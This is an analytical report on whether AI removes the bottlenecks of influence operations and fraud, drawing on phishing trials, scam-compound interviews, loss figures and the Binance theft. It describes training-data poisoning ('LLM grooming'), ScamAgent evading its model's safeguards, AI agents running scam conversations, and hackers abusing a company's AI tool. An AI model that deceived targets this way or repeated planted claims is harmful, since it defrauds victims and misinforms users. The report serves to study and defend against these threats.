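This experiment is about a company that secretly steers its own chatbot. An operator with fake accounts can instead go to forums where people already discuss politics, which should produce many more openings. But strangers on a forum have no reason to trust a new account or to keep talking to it for 14 minutes. Neither experiment shows which effect is larger.

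### Agents that build an audience

Even if reach is the main limit on influence operations, AI may ease it, because a following can be built through labour. The mimicry stage in Clint Watts's model, in which personas blend in with their audience, can take months. If an AI agent can do that work, AI supplies reach as well as text, though more slowly. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to map social networks, join vulnerable communities and stay in them for long periods, and test many versions of a message.

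They also think a swarm could work without a large account. Many small accounts in one community could create an impression of agreement, and people often adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. Repetition also helps. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people become more inclined to believe a claim after seeing it repeatedly. Operators used to repeat claims by copying and pasting, which made them easy to detect, but AI can reword every copy.

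There is still little evidence of such operations. In November 2025 Sadek and Fulde-Hardy said they had not seen compelling evidence of a campaign like the one described in leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that claimed to profile users and write tailored messages for them. The MEK-linked network's agent, which Anthropic has since described, talked to people through a copy of a real activist's account, so it relied on the activist's existing audience. The people behind "No Bell" also seem to have taken a shortcut, since their page "Kenya Watchtower" had previously been called "Farmtown5" and probably came from a supplier.

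A persuasive case would be one in which new accounts run by an agent gained real followers and replies over several months, faster or more cheaply than accounts run by people. Even then, attention would remain scarce, and if many operators deployed such agents, they would compete for the same readers. The accounts would also still have to pass the platforms' checks.

### Text planted for chatbots

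An operator might also write for chatbots rather than for the people who use them, a tactic Schroeder and colleagues call "LLM grooming". Their example is "Pravda", a pro-Kremlin network that publishes the same articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and get few visitors, which suggests that the articles are meant for the software that collects web pages for training language models. If the tactic works, models later trained on these pages repeat the false claims to people who have never seen the network.

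This would ease both limits at once, because a chatbot already has an audience that trusts it to some degree. However, the operators' purpose is inferred from the design of their sites, and models may not absorb what they publish. Developers filter their training data, and a few hundred copies of a claim may compete with thousands of accurate articles.

What people ask chatbots also limits the opportunities. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 per cent. But someone who does ask has already raised the subject, whereas the covert chatbot in their experiment had to wait for the user to do so. Planted text probably has the best chance of shaping answers to obscure questions, such as those about an accusation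 against a local candidate, because a model can find little else to draw on.

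## Does AI remove the main limit on fraud?

An influence operation needs a large audience, but a fraudster can make a living from a few people who pay. In many scams, most of the work is finding those people and talking to them, and AI can now do much of it at almost no cost. Whether fraudsters take more money as a result depends on the later stages, persuading victims to pay and moving the money out of reach of banks and courts. The evidence suggests that AI is easing the main limit on scams that depend on long conversations. It has helped much less with the biggest thefts, which depend on access to a few well-placed people and on laundering the proceeds.

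### Research and lures

Until 2024, studies had found that AI needed a person's help to write phishing emails as good as an expert's. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested this again on 101 people recruited mainly through universities. They told them to expect marketing emails tailored to their background, randomly divided them into four groups and counted how many clicked the link in a phishing email.

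| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking | 56% |

The AI searched the web for each target, wrote a profile and used it to write a tailored email. The profile was accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 per cent. The researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, taking about 34 minutes on each, while the AI did it for roughly four cents.

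Each group had only about 25 people, so a single click moved its click rate by four percentage points. The experts also wrote one email about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient. The trial therefore shows that an AI's tailored email can match an expert's general one, but not that AI matches an expert who spends half an hour on each target.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training. Given only a person's email address, their software searched the web, wrote a profile and composed a message from an invented academic contact, using small open-weight models on the researchers' own hardware. A researcher with phishing expertise wrote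 100 personal emails from the same information, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining employees received a generic email.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal, by the researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personal, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. (They give the AI's rate as 10.0 per cent of emails sent, but the other rates as percentages of emails delivered.) This probably overstates the effect, because the personal emails went only to people with some information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to people with none. The researchers also sent generic emails to a few hundred people with public profiles, and between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent of them clicked,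 depending on the email and the size of the profile. Compared with this group, the AI's personal emails came closer to doubling the click rate.

The time and money needed to get each click matter more than the click rate. To get 100 clicks, the researcher would have to write about 410 emails, which would take 48 hours. The AI would need about 960 emails, which would cost about $29 in total. The university had told its spam filter to let the trial through, but this probably gave the AI little advantage, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it separately.

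More personal detail did not always make the emails more effective. People with the most information online clicked less than those with little, apparently because the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the specific facts. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers judge emails that GPT-4o had written about their jobs. Each added layer of detail, such as their duties or a colleague's name, raised the odds of workers saying they would click by 28 per cent. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake, so their answers show what sounds plausible, not what they would do at work. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found AI emails written from social media data less suspicious than real phishing samples.

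Older people may be more vulnerable, but the evidence is thin. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them clicked. The study had no human-written emails, so it cannot show whether AI did better than an ordinary scammer. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

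The main gap in all these trials is that they stop at the click, when the fraudster still has to get a payment. If the next stage is a fake login page, the extra clicks produce more stolen passwords, which Florêncio and Herley found were already plentiful in 2010. If the next stage is a conversation, they produce more people waiting for a reply.

### Weeks of conversation

The fullest account of how scam compounds use their staff comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of the compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The compounds specialised in romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, which has three stages:

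1. In the hook, workers message strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and quickly find out each person's job, city and investment experience.
2. In the line, a worker builds trust over weeks or months by playing an attractive, self-made persona. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry because most men would not ask about the details.
3. In the sinker, senior staff move the victim onto a fake investment platform. They often allow small withdrawals at first, press for larger sums, and invent fees when the victim tries to take the money out.

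In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on the hook and line stages. The remaining 13 per cent extracted the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

The way workers chose victims also suggests that conversation was the bottleneck, which a large payroll alone does not prove. They dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts. According to Herley's argument about Nigerian scam emails, scammers are this selective when every conversation takes effort.

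From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of the insiders about AI. All of them reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies based on the chat so far. Fewer than 35 per cent described experiments with automation, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. None reported an AI running the whole line stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

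The balance has probably shifted since then. Squire's simulated marketplace scams cost about 1.5 cents a conversation, though a romance scam lasts far longer. By April 2026, the dating-app studio that Anthropic banned was running thousands of AI personas and employed people mainly for video calls. The studio sold chat rather than fake investments, but the daily work was much the same. Compounds that use forced labour also have costs beyond wages. They have to house, feed and train their workers and secure protection from local authorities, and they risk police raids.

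Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could do the work of the line stage. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, believing both were people. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the other was a member of university staff with six hours of training. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so for the AI and four for the person. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

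The human partners were a weak stand-in for real scammers, who have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The two partners also recommended different apps. Above all, the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets ignore the first message. The app was free, so the result is weak evidence about who would hand over savings. But the study used AI models from early 2025, and current ones are much better.

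The volunteers sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI partner. Several described it as a good listener, and its software restarted the conversation after long silences. The staff members chatted as part of their jobs, without competing duties, so a lack of time probably does not explain the gap. This attentiveness would be as useful to an operator as eloquence, since the scam depends on becoming part of the victim's routine.

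Some volunteers became suspicious during the week, but nearly all talked themselves out of it. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that people notice the signs when they have a reason to look, in which case a warning during the relationship might help.

Automatic filters did badly because each message is harmless by itself. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely available moderation tools on 250 synthetic romance-baiting chats. The tools flagged some chats, but always by mistake, such as by treating a compliment as harassment. One of the tools had caught 97.6 per cent of simulated tax scams, which contain open threats. The researchers suggest software that follows a conversation over weeks and looks for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk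 of money.

If AI took over all the chatting in the Myanmar division, about 40 of the 300 staff would be left. The same scam would then be cheaper to run and harder to raid. The syndicate could also bring many more victims to the sinker stage, but only as many as the senior staff had time to handle. Insiders consistently said that companies kept this stage for their most skilled people, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. The "Date Bait" scammers split the work in a similar way, with a chatbot handling the start and staff leading victims to the final demand.

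### Voices and faces

Phone scams also take a lot of labour, because a scammer has to stay on the line for the whole call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices, summarises two systems that researchers built to automate these calls. ViKing connects a language model to speech synthesis and a telephone line. In controlled experiments, it got people to disclose sensitive information at rates the study calls substantial. Volunteers in such experiments risk no money of their own, so these rates are not a forecast for real calls. ScamAgent can sustain a scam call over many turns and get past the safeguards of the model it uses.

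People also struggle to recognise cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

The best-known deepfake fraud dates from early 2024. A finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but stopped worrying after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The employee then sent about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 transfers.

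The fake video's only role in that chain was to reassure a person who already had doubts. A call to the finance chief's usual number would have exposed the fraud. A rule requiring a second person to confirm large payments through a separate channel might also have stopped it. Neither defence requires anyone to spot a fake face, so both should still work as deepfakes improve.

North Korean hackers have since made much more money from a scheme called FaceStealer. Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) reports that US authorities seized digital tools the hackers used in it. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) links the scheme to deepfakes and hijacked messaging apps. AiSeek's *U.S. freezes more than $1.2 billion in stolen Binance assets* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement, says the scheme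 took in more than $400 million over 18 months and that the FBI seized over 900 webcam videos of victims. The hackers may have used the videos to impersonate those victims to their contacts, in which case each theft supplied material for the next. The $400 million is the total for the scheme, so it does not show how much depended on synthetic video.

### What the loss figures count

If AI had removed a major limit on fraud, the effect should eventually appear in losses. The only official attempt to count AI-related losses separately comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which recorded $20.9 billion in total losses for 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the million or so complaints, about 2 per cent, referred to AI. Those complaints reported losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the total.

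KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists the uses of AI that the FBI described, including fake social media profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos of public figures or relatives. But victims can report only what they noticed, and most of the volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment would have had no reason to mention AI until the researchers told them about it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI itself warned the figure could be too low. Some complaints may also inflate the figure, since someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" platform might mention AI even if the scammers hadn't used any.

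Complaints that mention AI involved average losses of about $40,000, roughly twice the figure for all complaints. This does not show that AI doubles a fraudster's takings, because investment scams, where losses are large with or without AI, made up $632 million of the $893 million lost in complaints that mention AI but a much smaller share of total losses, at $8.6 billion. Romance-baiting probably belongs largely in this category too, since its victims believe they are investing. The IC3 brochure lists "confidence/romance" fraud separately, at $929 million.

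FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* gives the British totals for 2025:

| Type of fraud in the UK | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised (the criminal makes the payment) | £703.4 million | down 5% |
| Authorised (the victim makes the payment) | £576.4 million | up 19% |
| Investment scams, part of authorised fraud | £221.5 million | up 40% |

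Losses from persuasion have risen, as one would expect if AI made persuasion cheaper. But criminals may also have moved to scams because banks had become better at stopping unauthorised payments, and that shift would produce the same table even without AI. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of fraud, or 70p in every £1 that criminals tried to steal. The 70p figure adds up only if it refers to unauthorised fraud, where the bank can stop a payment that its customer did not make.

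UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the source of these totals, has chapters on cards, cheques, online banking and authorised payments, but none on AI. In the accompanying press release, UK Finance blames "advances like AI" for helping criminals to industrialise their operations, but gives no measurement of their effect. The trade body published the report with BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud detection.

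Estimates for Southeast Asia are even rougher. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that online scams in East and Southeast Asia caused losses of $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023, but it did not separate out losses involving AI. The gap between its low and high estimates is more than 20 times the FBI's figure for AI-related losses in the United States.

In early 2026 Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, estimated that scams linked by payments to sellers of AI tools took in 4.5 times as much per operation as scams without such links. The company benefits when customers worry about these scams. The comparison is also doubtful because a large, successful scam is more likely to have money to spend on AI tools.

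### Getting the money out

Fraudsters who take payment by bank transfer may still face the shortage of mules that Florêncio and Herley described. Chatbots can help recruit mules, since the job offer is also a scripted conversation, but they do not make each mule's account last longer.

AI could ease this shortage more directly by creating fake account holders. Many banks let customers open an account remotely with a photo of an identity document and a short video of their face, and a fraudster can fake both. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly in attempts to get round identity checks. If such accounts were cheap to open and lasted long enough, fraudsters would no longer need to recruit a person for each one. The loss figures measure stolen money rather than fraudulent accounts, so they do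 not show how often this works.

Operators can also use real identities instead of deepfakes. Those in the compounds bought other people's identities to register social media and dating profiles, which often cost $70 to $100 each. A usable bank account presumably costs more. But as long as people will sell their documents, a fabricated identity saves the operator some money without providing anything they couldn't already get.

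Romance-baiting largely avoids the problem because the victims pay in cryptocurrency. The scammers don't have to deceive a receiving bank, and no one can simply reverse the payment. They still have to launder the proceeds, but online markets, many of them on Telegram, sell this service for a commission. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in four years. Even if that figure is several times too high, these scammers have moved billions of dollars a year.

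This suggests that different frauds have different limits. Better lures probably add little to thefts from bank accounts until operators find more accounts to receive the money. In romance-baiting, launderers have handled large sums while most of the staff were busy chatting, so cheaper conversation should raise that scam's output, at least until the closers or the laundering services reach capacity. The figures are not enough to confirm the increase, but the compounds' division of labour is a good reason to expect it.

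### The Binance theft

The largest theft of 2026 did not depend on cheap conversation at all. On 29 October hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, which North Korea denies. Reuters (2026), in *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer*, summarised the company's account of what happened:

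- In June an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a coding tool after seeing an advertisement for it. It was an AI tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the employee's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team.
- In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through interviews with a fictitious company, including a video meeting with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded malicious code.
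- On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the computers of two wallet developers.
- On 29 October they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run the script that took the money.

The hackers prepared for more than four months, and The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the theft took minutes. They needed to deceive only two engineers. Whether the chief executive in the video meeting was an actor or a deepfake, they needed only one convincing performance, so AI that makes each conversation cheaper would have saved them very little.

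AI helped the hackers mainly because Binance used it. The first employee wanted an AI coding tool, which made a tampered version good bait, and the company's own assistant gave the hackers a route from one engineer's computer to the wallet team. The case supports the worry that a company that gives an AI tool broad access to its systems also gives that access to anyone who takes over an employee's account, which is a different problem from automated scams. Limiting what the tool can do, and requiring a person on another device to approve access to wallet systems, would address this more directly than looking for AI-written messages.

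The June episode also shows why breaking the chain once was not enough. Binance stopped the first attempt early, but the hackers kept what they had learned and came back three months later by another route. Hutchins and colleagues described the same pattern in 2011.

Moving the money was harder than stealing it. By 12 November, two weeks after the theft, cryptocurrency platforms had frozen about $2.7 billion, or 43 per cent of the total. Greig reports that the US Justice Department had court authorisation to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of this. Coins on a public ledger are easy to follow, and a sum this large attracts more attention than the smaller amounts a scam compound moves from thousands of victims.

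The hackers have kept laundering the rest through exchanges, mixers (services that pool many users' coins to hide where they came from) and bridges (services that move value from one blockchain to another). Several blockchain security firms told reporters that the laundering uses new, automated methods. These firms sell tools for detecting such activity, so they may have an interest in saying so, but automation would make sense because the hackers have to move the coins before platforms can block them.

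Freezing stolen money does not return it. On 2 December, five weeks after the theft, The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the recovery of $28 million as the first major one. Based on the November figures, about $3.6 billion remained unfrozen, four times the losses that the FBI linked to AI in all of 2025.

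## What does breaking the early stages achieve?

Kill chain designers tend to favour intervening as early as possible. If an early defence works, there is no victim to compensate or false story to correct. Nimmo and Hutchins began their chain with the purchase of accounts so that a platform could act before an operator had contacted anyone, and FS-ISAC encouraged banks to "look left" from the stolen payment towards the first phishing message.

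The drawback is that operators can easily repeat a step that costs them little. In the invented three-stage fraud, a message cost a tenth of a cent, so the scammer loses only that much when a filter catches one. Getting one victim as far as a payment took about 2,000 messages and 20 conversations, which cost $102 in total. The scammer loses all of that if a bank stops the payment.

Spare capacity also protects the operator. The scammer got 1,000 replies a day and could answer 200, so a filter would have needed to stop more than 80 per cent of the messages before takings fell. After AI took over the conversations and cash-out became the bottleneck, that threshold fell to 60 per cent. If the scammer could then cash out 100 payments a day, every blocked message would reduce the takings. AI can therefore make early defences more useful by removing the bottleneck in the middle of the chain.

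### Three sources of ideas

Goldstein and colleagues built their chain around the language model. A propagandist needs four things to use one, and defenders can try to remove any of them.

| What the propagandist needs | Stage of intervention | One possible measure | Its weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model that writes realistic text | Model design and construction | Build models whose output is easier to detect | Operators can pick a different model |
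| Reliable access to it | Model access | Restrict who can use it and for what | Needs cooperation between competing companies |
| A way to distribute the text | Content dissemination | Require proof that a person is posting | Determined operators can often cheat the test |
| An audience it can influence | Belief formation | Teach media literacy | May reduce trust in accurate reporting too |

They assessed each measure for technical feasibility, social feasibility, side effects and impact, and found none that did well on all four. For example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would have a large impact but is impossible. Warning people about such text is easy but achieves little. Some measures could backfire. A model trained to stick to the facts might help a propagandist, because slanted but accurate text can persuade people better than lies. Disrupting the first two stages also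 affects only operators who need a model, and influence operations ran without one for decades.

DISARM's Blue list of countermeasures covers far more. It sorts them by the earliest stage at which a defender would probably use them, according to *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*. In the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Blue framework*, 28 of the 140 entries come under the first tactic, Plan Strategy. Many of these, such as "Create culture of civility", would improve a society without interrupting any particular operator. Later entries are more specific, such as adding friction to account creation or seizing the servers that run a botnet.

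Blue also lists running a competing disinformation campaign, marked "not recommended". According to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Documentation*, the 2019 workshop aimed to record every response that people had observed or could think of. Blue is therefore a good source of ideas, but defenders have to find out elsewhere which of them work.

Miller (2024) would use Blue more selectively. In *Directing Responses Against Illicit Influence Operations (D-RAIL)*, published by EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels group that studies disinformation, Miller argues that most online lies, such as those about height on dating apps, do not need a public response. Miller also argues that many influence campaigns work by amplifying true stories, and concludes that defenders should target the people, money and infrastructure behind an operation. This also affects fewer bystanders than acting against false speech in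 general.

D-RAIL has eight links, adapted from Nimmo and Hutchins. It splits engagement into capturing an audience and exploiting its attention, and adds a final link in which the operator learns from the results. Miller suggests ways to break each link. For example, polling companies could check who their customers are, which would make it harder for an operator to study an audience. For every proposed measure, the defender asks whether it is acceptable, practicable, effective and affordable, and whether it might harm anyone else.

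Miller also wants defenders to compare what a response costs them with what it achieves. Even if the campaign survives, a response can count as a partial success if it damages the operator's ability to publish or produces better evidence of who is responsible. Miller's premise is that influence is "harder to have than to stop", yet early action is not always the best choice under D-RAIL. Miller ranks attacks on what sustains a campaign, such as its income, among the most effective responses.

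### ChatGPT refuses, and the campaign goes ahead

The best test of a refusal is the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi. In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan it, after Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI lists six parts to the proposal:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi
- attacking Takaichi's position on immigration, partly through emails to politicians from invented foreign residents
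- stirring up complaints about the cost of living
- accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings
- directing anger at American tariffs, to distract from relations with China
- spreading favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which was now under way. The report's five topics broadly matched the plan, with only Inner Mongolia missing.

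OpenAI searched for a hashtag (meaning "right-wing symbiont") named in the report and found it on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot, beside memes about Takaichi. In November a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes, so the operators seem to have been correcting their work as they went. The content did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

The user could have turned to a Chinese open-weight model for help. Their other reports described teams in one province, where 300 people worked on such operations, experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this and does not know whether one of these models wrote the final plan. Either way, the refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most.

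Removing accounts seems to have hurt the operation more. The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, and the posts OpenAI could still find had hardly any readers. Small audiences were not unusual for these operators. In another update, the user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. The count does not show how many posts failed because of takedowns and how many because nobody was interested.

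The user's return to ChatGPT helped investigators, because OpenAI learned the hashtag from the status report. A ban makes the operator find another tool, but it also ends that source of information. OpenAI banned this account and published its findings, which other companies could use to look for related accounts.

Goldstein and colleagues describe access restrictions as a collective action problem, since each provider gains customers by being less strict than the others. They also expected restrictions to be more useful when the restricted models were much better than freely available ones. By that reasoning, refusals matter little for memes and short comments, which open-weight models produce well enough, but may matter more for an agent that has to run thousands of conversations.

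Refusals have a similar weakness against fraud. Most of the models in Squire's furniture scam complied, so a scammer refused by one model could try another. A provider strict enough to stop these requests would also refuse people writing fiction or training bank staff.

The case also shows how operators can use account removal against their critics. The user described provoking Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of reports about his replies. OpenAI could not verify the reports, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. The operators also claimed to have supported some false reports with AI-generated screenshots, and a security official spoke of sending a platform forged American county court documents. If platforms remove accounts faster and on less evidence, these tactics will work better.

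### The price of a fake account

Opening an account usually requires a phone number that can receive a code by text message. Vendors sell these codes by the thousand. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks their prices on more than 500 platforms. Average prices for the year to July 2025 varied greatly by country.

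| Country where the number is registered | Average price of one verification |
| --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Verifying an account on X cost an average of 10 cents worldwide, so the operators of the campaign against Takaichi could have verified 200 new accounts for $20. Even at the Japanese price, they would have paid less than $1,000, which is little for an organisation with hundreds of staff. Higher prices would do more to deter someone who goes through thousands of accounts and earns a few cents from each. An operator who loses an old account can replace its phone number more easily than its followers.

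The listed price of a verification code can be misleading because some codes fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of codes from one large vendor worked, compared with over 90 per cent from another. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise and block. If both vendors charged 26 cents a code with no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second. Blocking virtual numbers raises the operator's costs considerably, but it also shuts out honest people who use them.

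*Identity Amortization* (2026) makes the opposite point, that an operator who reuses a number pays less per account than the price of a code suggests. It uses older prices for Google accounts, 14 cents for a code and 14 to 42 cents for a SIM card. If one card verifies five accounts, each account costs between 3 and 8 cents. A platform could raise that cost by limiting each number to one account, but this would cause problems for families who share a phone.

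There is clearer evidence that SIM card rules have moved the trade in account verifications than that they have reduced it. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications in September 2025 but continued to sell those of other countries. Such a ban does little to hinder an operator on Facebook, where an account registered in one country can post about another's election without most users noticing. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to a visible phone number, so operators need local ones. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. A national SIM rule should therefore protect messaging apps better than open social networks.

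Britain's ban on SIM farms, devices that run five or more SIM cards to send texts or calls in bulk, has just taken effect and will be a useful test of breaking the early stages. Jackson's *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (2026) reports that a mobile operator's data helped police make eight arrests and recover more than a million stolen card details. Some businesses have honest reasons to own SIM farms, and the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives guidance on legitimate uses.

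In an earlier European operation, in October 2025, police seized about 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 cards from one supplier, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports that the network also offered its scam methods and tools to others, and that over 3,000 victims had lost several million euros. Removing a supplier like this disrupts many customers at once. The Cambridge analysis ends before these raids, so it cannot show whether they raised prices or for how long.

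Vendors have sources of phone numbers that SIM laws don't affect. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA* describes malware that intercepts verification codes on infected Android phones, which lets criminals open accounts with the owners' numbers without their knowledge. Registration rules also burden honest users. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023), a study of Kenya and Tanzania, cites earlier research showing that people without identity documents turn to SIM cards registered by someone else. It also cites a UN refugee agency warning that displaced people may have to pay unofficial fees to keep using such cards.

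### Doppelgänger after the seizures

The US Justice Department (2024) announced in September 2024 that it was seizing 32 internet domains used by Doppelgänger, the Russian operation that imitates news sites. It accused three Russian companies of running the campaign under the direction of the Russian presidential administration. The seizures relied on money laundering and trademark law, so prosecutors did not need a court to judge the opinions in the articles.

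DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, found twelve new sites that the operators had created within a day to replace some of the seized ones. *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) shows that the new sites kept the old names and changed only the ending, to .cc, .co, .pw or .so. The operators registered some of them seconds apart. A domain bought in bulk can cost less than a dollar, whereas a seizure takes investigators, lawyers and a judge.

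Doppelgänger was also designed to keep running when it lost parts. DFRLab's *The Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (2024) describes links that sent readers through several intermediate domains before they reached the fake site, and Facebook accounts that the operators abandoned after buying one advertisement. According to DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025), the operators were still promoting their stories on X between December 2024 and February 2025.

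The seizures took away the operation's flagship site, Recent Reliable News, which had published in ten languages. EEAS found that the operation attracted little genuine engagement in 2025, but the seizures may not be the reason. The new sites kept the old names, which made them easy to recognise. A registrar that refused those names under any domain ending might have caused the operators more trouble than the seizures did, though registrars elsewhere might still have sold the names, and the operators could have invented new ones.

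### What operators did after exposure

Spamouflage has been publicly exposed several times. Meta linked it to Chinese law enforcement in August 2023, and the US Justice Department charged Chinese police officers that year over a campaign to harass dissidents abroad. In May 2024, OpenAI exposed a Spamouflage website that published personal information about critics of the Chinese government. In late 2025, the ChatGPT user behind the Takaichi campaign described that site as the work of "cyber special operations" teams, which were still running campaigns.

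The German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger* similarly concludes that American efforts in general have not deterred foreign operators, who have instead refined their methods. Miller observes that Doppelgänger's operators responded to bans and sanctions by hiding better. Nobody knows how large these operations would have become without the publicity, so the evidence that these efforts fail to deter operators is stronger than the evidence that exposure doesn't help.

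Exposing a campaign is more likely to work when it reaches people who have been helping the campaign without knowing it. Miller recommends telling influencers, researchers and journalists which interests a campaign really serves. An African editor who learns that Dr Manuel Godsin probably does not exist can stop publishing him that day, and the operator then has to invent a new expert.

Exposing a campaign achieves less when the company that could act does not. Alliance4Europe, a group that coordinates work against disinformation, had been tracking accounts associated with Doppelgänger on X since June 2024 and reporting them. It was still asking X to stop them shortly before the German elections of February 2025, in *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions*. Fraudsters have even less to fear from publicity, since they can change a company name as easily as a domain.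 Publicity helps against them mainly by warning possible victims, as the FBI did about the fake law firms in "False Witness".

### Labels and detectors

Provenance systems attach a record of a file's origin to the file. AI-text detectors look for signs that a model wrote a passage. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have shown that either has reduced the reach of an influence operation or the money scammers take.

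Goldstein and colleagues explained in 2023 why AI-generated text would be hard to detect. A social media post has little room for a statistical fingerprint, and an operator can vary a model's settings or switch to a model that leaves no mark. A provenance standard is useful only once it is widely adopted, because as long as most genuine photographs have no label, a missing label doesn't help identify a fake. They also noted that cooperation between platforms and AI companies may not work in encrypted channels, where many scams take place.

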